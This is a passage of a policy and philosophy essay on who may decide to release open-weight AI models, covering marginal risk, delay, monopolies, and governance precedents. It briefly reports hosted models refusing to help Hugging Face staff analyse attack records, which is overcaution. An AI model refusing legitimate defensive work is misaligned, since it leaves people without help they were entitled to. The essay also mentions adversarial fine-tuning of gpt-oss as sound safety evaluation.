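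A strict consequentialist might still accept the excuse in the rare case where the prediction is exactly right. She would say that if B could not have changed what happened to anyone, its only reason to refuse was to keep its own hands clean. Glover also discussed this reason when he considered Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that falsehood may rule the world, but not with his help. He doubted that clean hands should matter so much when people's lives depend on the outcome. Most people feel otherwise about the contract killer, but publishing a model is often fine, unlike killing, which is almost always wrong.

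Someone who would be replaced if they refused can sometimes do some good by going ahead. In a case that Bernard Williams published in 1973, a chemist called George can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will get the job, so George could slow the work down by accepting it. A developer might similarly defend publishing a fairly safe model before a reckless rival could publish a dangerous one. But George would keep the other chemist out of the job, whereas the developer's release doesn't stop the rival from publishing its model too. The safe release helps only if it removes the rival's reason to build the dangerous model, perhaps by winning over the rival's customers.

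The fact that another developer would have made the release anyway also doesn't give B standing to make it. If several burglars are watching an empty house, the first to break in doesn't come to own the silver he takes, even if the owner would have lost it anyway.

The argument is stronger in one way for people born much later. If C was certain to publish, B took almost no options away from them, because by 2070 hardly anyone will care whether the weights came out in month 4 or month 9, unless something terrible happened in between. They can still complain that B made a decision that wasn't its to make, and they could have made the same complaint about C if C had published instead.

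### Marginal risk

Policymakers use a more careful form of this reasoning when they ask about marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. This compares the release with what people can already get, so it requires less guesswork about what rivals might do later. Testers can give the same simulated attack to a new model and to the best earlier open one and see which gets further. The approach is also fair to developers, since it would be strange to forbid a model because it explains something that anyone can read in a library.

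Test scores measure only part of the risk, however. Bengio and colleagues note that estimating how a release will change the risk once people are using the model is complex and depends on the context. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable by itself.

Suppose a regulator accepts any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than a tenth of its current level, and one such release comes out every month. If the chance starts at 1 percent, it reaches 1.1 percent after the first release and about 3.1 percent after a year. After two years it is:

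1% × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8%

The regulator would surely have refused a single model that raised the chance from 1 to 9.8 percent. It has allowed the same increase in 24 steps, because each release became part of the baseline for the next. The developers are much like Glover's bandits, each of whom took only one bean from a bowl.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what can enter the baseline. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually came down, but copies kept circulating, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A later open model with the same defect might add little to the total risk, and a regulator who looked only at marginal risk would struggle to explain why its developer should fix it. DeepSeek's L1 has a similar weakness, since it lets the company publish any model weaker than the strongest open one,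 however dangerous the strongest one is.

One alternative is to judge each model by what it can do. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for assessing the risk of Chinese systems in absolute terms, not just by how far behind they are. By that standard, a model that can contribute to serious cyberattacks is a concern even if a better one is already public.

But once the total risk reached an absolute limit, a regulator would have to refuse even a release that added almost no danger and might help a great many people, while every earlier model stayed in circulation. This would in effect punish the latest developer for what the others had done. The regulator could instead divide the permitted total among developers in advance. It would then have to decide how much each one gets, since first come, first served would reward whoever published fastest.

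## Whether withholding a model needs the same justification

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access instead, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. The chosen organisations could start repairing their software at once, while a small hospital that ran its own systems had to wait and had no say in who got access first.

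Cases like this raise the symmetry objection, which is that a developer that keeps a capable model closed also decides alone for others, and nobody elected it either. If Moonshot needed someone's authority to publish K3, then Anthropic seems to have needed it to hold back Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more or less conceded the point. Fortune (2025) reports that in a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions.

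One reply is that refusing to give people something doesn't make them worse off. Robert Nozick defended a version of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A researcher who makes a new drug from materials that anyone can get, and sells it only on his own terms, leaves others no worse off than if he had never made it. But Nozick also held that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if there were others when he acquired it. Most withheld models are like the drug, but a model would become more like the water hole if people could no longer manage without such a model and nobody else could supply it.

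### Openness as dispersal of power

Many defenders of open weights think releasing a model is better justified than withholding it, because withholding concentrates power that release would disperse. Their best-known statement is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appeared on 24 July, three days before K3's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 companies backing it at launch. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and the list passed 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, though Anthropic did not sign.

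The letter's signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure", because attackers can breach a closed model and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

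Ben Brooks had made a similar case in August 2025 in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warning of "digital feudalism". He argues that if only closed companies have the best models, workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent their tools from a handful of firms and won't be able to inspect or adapt them. By his count, developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

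The neorepublican idea of domination supports this argument better than it supported the complaint against the dead. A developer that publishes weights gives up its power over them, whereas a host keeps that power and can use it at any time. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with an American order, its customers could not prevent it. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* praises open weights for ending a dependency that lets one government switch off another country's capability overnight. However, a host does not dominate customers much if they can easily move to another. Releasing a very dangerous model would also replace the host's power over people with that of many strangers, whom people can control even less.

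Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, doubts that a host's control achieves much. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that the power to revoke access comes from a contract, so it reaches only the company's own customers, and the criminals Amodei worries about were never customers. This is a good argument where an equally capable open model already exists. It fails for a model well ahead of every open one, because a criminal who wants to use that model has to become a customer, get access through one, or steal it.

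Krikorian also thinks power is moving from models to the software around them, which determines what a model can access and remember. He gives the example of farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software, which took years of lawsuits to start winning back. If he is right, his own side's case is weaker, because publishing weights disperses less power than the letter suggests. Mozilla's figures are consistent with this, as open models do about a third of the world's AI work and bring in about 4 percent of the money. The hardware that K3 needs limits the dispersal further. Releasing a model that large mainly transfers power from one laboratory to the companies that own data centres, several of which signed the letter.

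### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because, he argued, legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. He asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said the tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend), and would have to be global to be effective.

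He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well, as the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines had shown.

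The word "necessarily" makes the disagreement look wider than it is. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models add risk. They differ mostly about what to do before anyone knows whether open models add risk. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, also finds Amodei's statement ambiguous because it doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests. Amodei endorses open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If a model that fails must stay private, Amodei's position could in time rule out open weights at the frontier without banning them as a category.

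Requiring closed models to pass the tests too partly concedes the symmetry objection. But a test of whether a model is safe to offer would not settle whom Anthropic may refuse.

Both sides also have money at stake. Hindustan Times notes that Nvidia benefits from a world of many small builders who all need chips, and that Meta can undercut its closed rivals with free models at no cost to its advertising business. OpenAI signed a letter that defends distillation as an ordinary technique, though it had accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Anthropic sells access to closed models at premium prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company reached a valuation of 965 billion dollars in May and was preparing to go public. Limits on chips and distillation would favour companies that already have the computing power. The Next Web adds that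 if Moonshot did copy Fable, Anthropic has suffered a direct commercial injury, but that this doesn't make the safety case wrong.

Commey explains why neither a company that keeps its models closed nor one that publishes them can reliably judge whether to release a model. A closed developer collects subscriptions and isn't harmed when others go without the protection a release would give them, so it may withhold too much. A developer that gains users or weakens a competitor by publishing may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

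### Keeping the choice open

The usual reply to the symmetry objection is that a withheld model can be released later, but a released one cannot be withdrawn. For example, by June users of Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Moonshot could not have limited K3 to 200 people once everyone had it.

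An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a release has a 70 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing 200 units of harm. Publishing today would do 10 units of good on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200), so a developer that had to publish now or never should publish. If it can instead wait a year, and waiting would reduce the release's later benefits and harms by a tenth, the result depends on what the developer learns in that year.

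| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 9 |
| Wait a year, with an even chance of detecting any harm | 36 |
| Wait a year and find out for certain | 63 |

A developer that was certain to learn the truth by waiting should wait unless the delay would destroy about 86 percent of the release's value. If it would learn nothing, even a small loss from delay is a reason to publish now. A developer learns a good deal from hosting a model for a while, because real users find faults that testers missed. It learns much less from a model kept unused on a locked server.

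Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open its option value. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) distinguishes this from a second view, on which a harm is irreversible because it destroys something distinctive, such as a species. The case for withholding weights depends almost entirely on option value, because hardly anyone in 2100 will regret the loss of a file's privacy for its own sake, but people then may badly want to be able to keep the file private.

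Withholding a model is reversible only while its weights exist. A company that deletes the only copy has also made an irreversible choice, and a bankrupt company may do so without meaning to. A developer that defends withholding on the grounds that it can be reversed, while release cannot, therefore has to store the weights securely.

### People who go without in the meantime

Sunstein also observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A developer that withholds a model can publish it later, but that won't undo the harm caused by the delay. If a patient dies in 2027 because her clinic had no model to read her scan, publishing the model in 2028 doesn't help her.

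*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), suggests that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be very harmful. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die if superintelligence is not developed. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

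This argument doesn't apply well to open weights. Bostrom's patients have no other treatment, but a developer can offer most of a model's benefits through a hosted service. The only people who have to wait for the weights are those who can't afford the service, can't send their data abroad, or can't get the service to do what they need. Counting only existing people also leaves out most of those who would live with a permanent release.

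Safeguards on hosted models can stop the wrong people, including those defending against an attack. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. According to Commey, the hosted models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and this case doesn't show that publishing every model would make the world safer.

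Commey's model helps to show who waits. In its baseline, which is illustrative, skilled attackers need about 13 months on average to get an equivalent model some other way, such as theft or a foreign release. Ordinary defenders need about 17 months. If each group's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, the probability of still having nothing after a year is:

Attackers: e^(−0.95) ≈ 39%  
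Defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%

An immediate release would therefore add somewhat more to defenders' abilities than to skilled attackers'. But casual criminals have hardly any other way to get the capability, so a release would give them nearly all of it at once. Withholding a model does the most good when the danger comes from casual criminals.

How much the losses from waiting should count depends on what else is at risk. Suppose that publishing a model would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill ten million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so a year of testing that halved the risk would save 5,000 lives on average, while the delay would lose 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 instead, the same year of testing would save 50 lives on average and still lose 1,000. Being able to release a model later is a poor reason to withhold one that reads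 medical scans and has no known way of causing a disaster.

### Monopolies that nobody can reverse

A developer can reverse its decision to withhold a model, but it may not want to, and the asymmetry between withholding and release assumes that somebody can eventually force it to. A company that was the only source of a technology everyone needed might grow too rich and well connected for any government to control. Alexander describes this worry as a choice between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". In Commey's model, closed control can also cause lasting losses, for example if politicians capture the provider or a service that everyone relies on fails. Closed control is the best policy under about 26 percent of the tested assumptions when these possible losses are low, and about 13 percent when they are high.

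In his statement, Amodei says he is less worried about open weights than about an authoritarian government using powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its people. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret. In that case, keeping a model closed would be the irreversible act.

Nothing of the kind had happened among companies by the summer of 2026. K3 was about three months behind the closed models it matched, and a three-month lead is not a monopoly. It could become one if a law stopped competitors, if a company used its private model to build better ones so quickly that no one could keep up, or if customers found it too expensive to leave, as the farmers did.

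Even then, publishing weights might not solve the problem. Companies can publish an older model and keep the better one, which preserves their lead. Brooks notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which the company released two days later. Publishing the most powerful model would do more against a monopoly, but it would also carry the most risk. A competition authority could instead order a company to sell access on fair terms, license the weights to rivals or split itself up. Later governments could revise such orders, but they couldn't undo a release. No such authority exists, however, if the monopolist is a government with an army.

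### One refusal among several developers

A refusal to publish a model lasts only until another developer publishes something equivalent, while a release is permanent whatever other developers do. Competition increases this difference in power. With five capable developers, one company can do little to deprive people of a useful model by withholding it, but it can release a dangerous one as irreversibly as if it were the only developer.

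In the formal model of the unilateralist's curse, giving every developer a veto reverses the bias, so that too few models are released instead of too many. A company that keeps its own weights private has such a veto only if no one else can build the AI model. A state that forbids every developer to publish has a veto within its borders, so it needs a better justification than a company that waits.

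Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that deserves confidence. That is a reasonable demand on a legislature, but it doesn't follow that a developer unsure about its own model should publish it.

The safeguard fails if all the developers refuse for the same reason. In 2025 Brooks thought he saw OpenAI and Meta converging on an unspoken agreement to publish only models behind the frontier. If five companies each earn more by selling access, their refusals are not independent judgements about risk, and nobody will correct them. Chinese developers kept publishing, for business reasons of their own. The ability to undo a refusal therefore depends on developers having different interests, and rules that only the richest companies can satisfy would weaken that ability.

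### How heavy the burden is

The asymmetry seems to place a burden of proof on the developer that wants to publish, but only if the model could plausibly do grave harm and waiting would reveal something useful. Neither condition holds for most small models, so their developers don't bear this burden. Özcan and colleagues propose a graduated version, in which openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

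Brooks would place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain. In August 2025, he could say that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. A year later, that was much harder to say about hacking, though the evidence on biological weapons remained thin. Either way, uncertainty is a poor reason to rush a permanent release. In the calculation above, waiting is valuable because the developer doesn't yet know whether the release is harmful and may soon find out.

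Alexander has a better argument against early restrictions. He expects the danger to grow gradually, so that AI would double a bioterrorist's effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold. A small disaster would then come first, and governments would react strongly. But a ban at that point would stop only later releases, because models already published would stay in circulation. His argument therefore works for models whose worst likely result is the small disaster. He concedes that biological attacks are so rare that none might occur in time to serve as a warning.

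No amount of testing can prove that a model is safe, so the burden of justification can't require such proof. If 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts. A rule that demanded certainty would in effect ban open weights. It is fair to ask a developer for evidence that it looked hard for the gravest harms, with the safeguards removed, and that another few months of looking would probably not change the answer. For a model that might help an amateur obtain a pathogen, even that evidence may be impossible to provide.

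Release carries the burden of justification on the assumption that wrongly withholding a model can be corrected and wrongly releasing it can't. If withholding would also be irreversible, neither choice carries that burden, and the two permanent risks must be compared directly. The comparison doesn't support a release that wouldn't break the monopoly, and a developer that claims withholding is irreversible should also be able to explain why courts, regulators and rivals can no longer break it. In July 2026 they still could, so Moonshot couldn't have justified releasing K3 this way, though the release probably needed little justification on grounds of risk.

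A developer that withholds a model also needs to justify doing so. Unlike a release, which happens once, withholding is a decision the company keeps making, and reasons that were good at first may no longer hold six months later. A company that withholds a model for fear of cyberattacks ought to release it, or find another reason not to, once defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit or an equivalent model is public.

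The symmetry objection succeeds on the question of standing. Anthropic had no more right than Moonshot to decide for the rest of the world, and meeting a burden of proof would not give either company that right. But if nobody yet has the standing to decide, keeping the weights private for a time, under someone's scrutiny, at least allows someone with a better claim to decide later.

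## Procedures that could give a release standing

If neither a company nor an electorate already has the right to decide for people born in 2070, a good procedure might give a release some of the standing it would otherwise lack. People often accept a decision they dislike because of the procedure behind it. A woman who loses a court case may think the judge got the facts wrong but still accept that he was entitled to rule, because both sides had a hearing and she can appeal.

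The arguments against a lone release suggest five questions to ask about any procedure:

1. Does it correct individual error, so that the most optimistic judge doesn't decide for everyone?
2. Does it answer to the people it affects, who can object and get a reply?
3. Does anyone speak for later people?
4. Does it reach the most permissive developer, who may be in another country?
5. Does it keep the choice open as long as possible?

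A procedure can do well on some of these and badly on others. If five developers averaged their estimates, they would avoid most mistakes, but nobody outside the five companies would have a say.

### The developer's own review

Many open-weight models are released with no checks except those the developer chooses to run. OpenAI's review of gpt-oss was one of the more careful examples. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release to run more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI trained the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and published the weights in August.

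Testing a deliberately corrupted version was sensible, because strangers can retrain published weights, and hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails appeared after the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, recommends the same approach. It says testers should judge an open model by the most that a well-equipped user could get out of it, since ordinary tests may show much less.

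Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI for applying its own standard, with nobody outside the company having any control over the result. The standard also gets easier to meet as existing models become more dangerous, because it compares new models with them. OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its methods, but they had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, so the public could only take their word that the models were safe.

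This objection would hold even if gpt-oss never hurt anyone. A company's review can catch some mistakes if its employees are free to disagree, but they see the same evidence and may own shares in it. A developer can improve its review by setting its standard before it sees the results. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 partly does this, though DeepSeek still decides whether a model meets the standard. A company could also give outsiders a veto over its releases, but it keeps the final say if it can cancel the veto whenever it likes.

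### Asilomar and the people who weren't there

Scientists have sometimes made such decisions together. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

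In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued similar rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them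 over the following years, as experience suggested that the early fears were excessive.

The moratorium was a good response to the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories could soon have done these experiments, and the most confident would have gone first. Instead, scientists pooled their judgement before anyone acted. They also kept the choice open, because researchers can run a postponed experiment later and regulators can relax a precaution.

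However, nearly everyone involved in the decision was a scientist, and many of them wanted to do the research they were judging. A few lawyers spoke and some journalists watched, but the laboratories' technicians, cleaners and neighbours had no part in it. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium.

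Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The city council halted the work and appointed a panel of local people, none of them a molecular biologist. The panel questioned experts on both sides for several months, then recommended that the research go ahead under safeguards somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The council made this law in 1977. So lay people can probably reach a sensible decision about a technical risk if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree.

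AI developers would find it harder to organise a conference like Asilomar. The biologists of 1974 mostly depended on a few public funders and had almost nothing to sell, and the NIH could later punish a careless laboratory by cutting its grant. Moonshot and its rivals compete for customers and operate in countries whose governments distrust each other. The NIH rules did not bind private companies even in biology, though companies followed them voluntarily.

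### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams submitted their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

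In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu specialists and including both team leaders. The group favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed its position, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

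The board had some new information. The revised papers made it clearer that ferrets infected with Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Officials had also found no workable way to send the missing details only to the health laboratories that needed them. A developer that wants to give its weights only to approved users faces the same difficulty.

The board's first recommendation was useful, even though the board later abandoned it, because it kept the details out of the journals until March, when the board could still change its mind. If the board had first approved publication, it could not have withheld the details later.

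It is harder to say whom the board answered to. American officials had chosen its members, mainly scientists, with some specialists in security and law. People in Indonesia and Egypt, where H5N1 was infecting humans, had no vote on the members. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce approval. The board could only advise, so the journals were free to ignore it. The Dutch government claimed more power and made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

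### Open models under the EU AI Act

Only a state can forbid a publication that every private body has approved. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on open models. Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have to produce certain documents if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

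This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Protection from theft is useful only until the developer publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers to do more before releasing an open model because they can't easily monitor it afterwards.

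The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers, though the Commission might find it difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

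The Act gives a developer good reasons to look for errors, but nobody else has to approve a release before it becomes irreversible. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but such an order can't remove private copies of published weights. The Commission answers to an elected parliament and to national governments, but they represent only the 27 member states, and nobody in the process has to represent later generations.

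### American testing and the FRONTIER Act

By the start of December 2026, the United States still relied mostly on voluntary review. In an order, President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House then shared draft testing standards with the leading laboratories but had not published any by the end of July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

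Because submission under the order is voluntary, a Chinese developer that publishes weights without submitting them isn't breaking it. American testers can examine a Chinese model once its developer offers it as a hosted service, as CAISI did with K3, but they have no right to see it earlier.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create binding rules for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that already sold access to a hosted model would need to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks when it opened the weights. This sensibly treats opening the weights as a separate decision from hosting the model. But the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time, and would not need anyone's approval for either.

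Larger developers would have more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Who | Threshold | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report before or at each deployment, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A public safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
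| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by an outside verifier that the government licenses |

An outside verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or deployment. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Similar limits might allow a licensing scheme to survive under the precedents in *Bernstein*. For an open model, such an order would be useful only before release.

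The bill also limits how far a developer can justify a dangerous model by pointing to an existing one. Its exclusion for information that people can already get elsewhere counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't rely on it just because another chatbot gives the same instructions. This protection may be incomplete, because another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a court might decide that help from a published model is publicly available.

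As written, the bill would probably not cover the most permissive developers. According to ChinaTalk, even K3 fell below the training threshold. An official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

Before he had read the bill in full, the blogger thezvi worried in *AI #179 Part 2* that it puts one official in charge of enforcement. If that official had no interest in enforcing it, the states could not step in, because the bill overrides their laws on the subject. He also discusses the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal that would require large providers to be able to shut a model down. It covers only hosted models, so the strictest requirement would apply to the models that are already easiest to stop.

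The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers of the next Congress. By 1 December Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

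### International agreement

A national law leaves out most of the people a release affects, and it may not apply to the developer most willing to publish. An agreement among all the countries with capable developers could include more of those people and cover more developers, but none existed at the end of 2026. Özcan and colleagues describe a summit in Paris in February 2025 that produced a declaration with 64 signatories, which did not include the United States or the United Kingdom. The declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular problems of advanced models. China's draft export rules might restrain some of the most permissive developers, but the Chinese government can change them without the consent of other countries.

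States would first have to agree on what to forbid. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel called in July 2026 for shared thresholds of unacceptable risk. They propose that a threshold should depend partly on resilience, or how well a society can withstand the harm. The same model might then be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, once hospitals have repaired their software.

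Making release conditional on societal resilience works better for a hosted model, which a developer can offer in one country and not in another. Once weights are published, people can copy them to any country, so one country's resilience does little to protect the others. A treaty would therefore need to set its threshold with the least prepared countries in mind, which richer countries and their developers might resist. The weights also stay in circulation, and nobody can measure how resilient societies will be in 2070.

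### Offices that speak for future people

Some governments have appointed people to look after the interests of later generations. In Wales, a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner, appointed by the Welsh government. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews whether they take proper account of the long term, and makes recommendations. A public body must publish its response to a recommendation, but it may refuse to follow it if it has a good reason or prefers another course. The commissioner can't veto a decision and has no power over a company that wants to publish a model.

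Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 members, all ordinary members of parliament, examine the government's report on the country's long-term prospects and study the effects of new technology. The committee influences debate, but it doesn't normally handle bills and can't block them. In the UN Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments promise to take the needs and interests of future people into account. The declaration isn't legally binding and gives nobody the power to enforce that promise.

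Two earlier offices had more power, according to González-Ricoy in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*. Israel's commissioner, created in 2001, could delay legislation that might harm later generations. Hungary's, created in 2008, could suspend administrative orders and ask the Constitutional Court to act. Israel closed its office after one term, and Hungary downgraded its own in 2012. Two cases don't prove much, but González-Ricoy gives reasons to expect such offices to be closed or weakened. Legislatures usually create them by ordinary law, so a later majority can easily abolish them, and people who aren't yet born can't object.

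Putting the duty in a constitution makes it harder to remove. Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, notes that 81 of 196 constitutions mention future generations and that about 32 of these impose a duty. He thinks these constitutional promises remain unfulfilled, and that legal texts and scattered new institutions aren't enough to fulfil them. A general duty to the future would also give a court little guidance on a particular model, since either publishing or withholding it might serve later people.

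The power to delay would suit AI releases quite well. A commissioner who could postpone a release for six months would keep the choice open without having to know what people in 2070 will want. If she were wrong, she would also do less damage than someone with a permanent veto.

But critics can say that a proxy whom nobody can correct isn't a representative. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representing people means acting in their interests in a way that responds to them. A member of parliament who misjudges her voters hears from them and may lose her seat, but the people of 2070 can't do this to a commissioner who misjudges them now. González-Ricoy cites Anja Karnein's warning that such officials may use the supposed interests of future people as a self-righteous excuse for neglecting the living.

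As a partial answer, he suggests that an office protecting later people's interests might do without their authorisation, just as doctors may treat an unconscious patient without her consent if they protect her interests. The comparison supports seeing the commissioner as a kind of guardian. However, a patient who wakes up can complain about her doctor while he is still practising, and a court can remove a bad guardian. Only living people could remove the commissioner, and they are the people she is supposed to restrain.

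A narrow mandate would reduce the danger of abuse. González-Ricoy thinks we owe people in the distant future enough for a decent life, which is easier to define than equality with us. A commissioner for AI could have the single task of opposing releases that might leave later people below that level, for example by making engineered epidemics a permanent threat. But González-Ricoy also points out that the more tightly elected politicians define and supervise the office, the less independent it is of their short-term interests.

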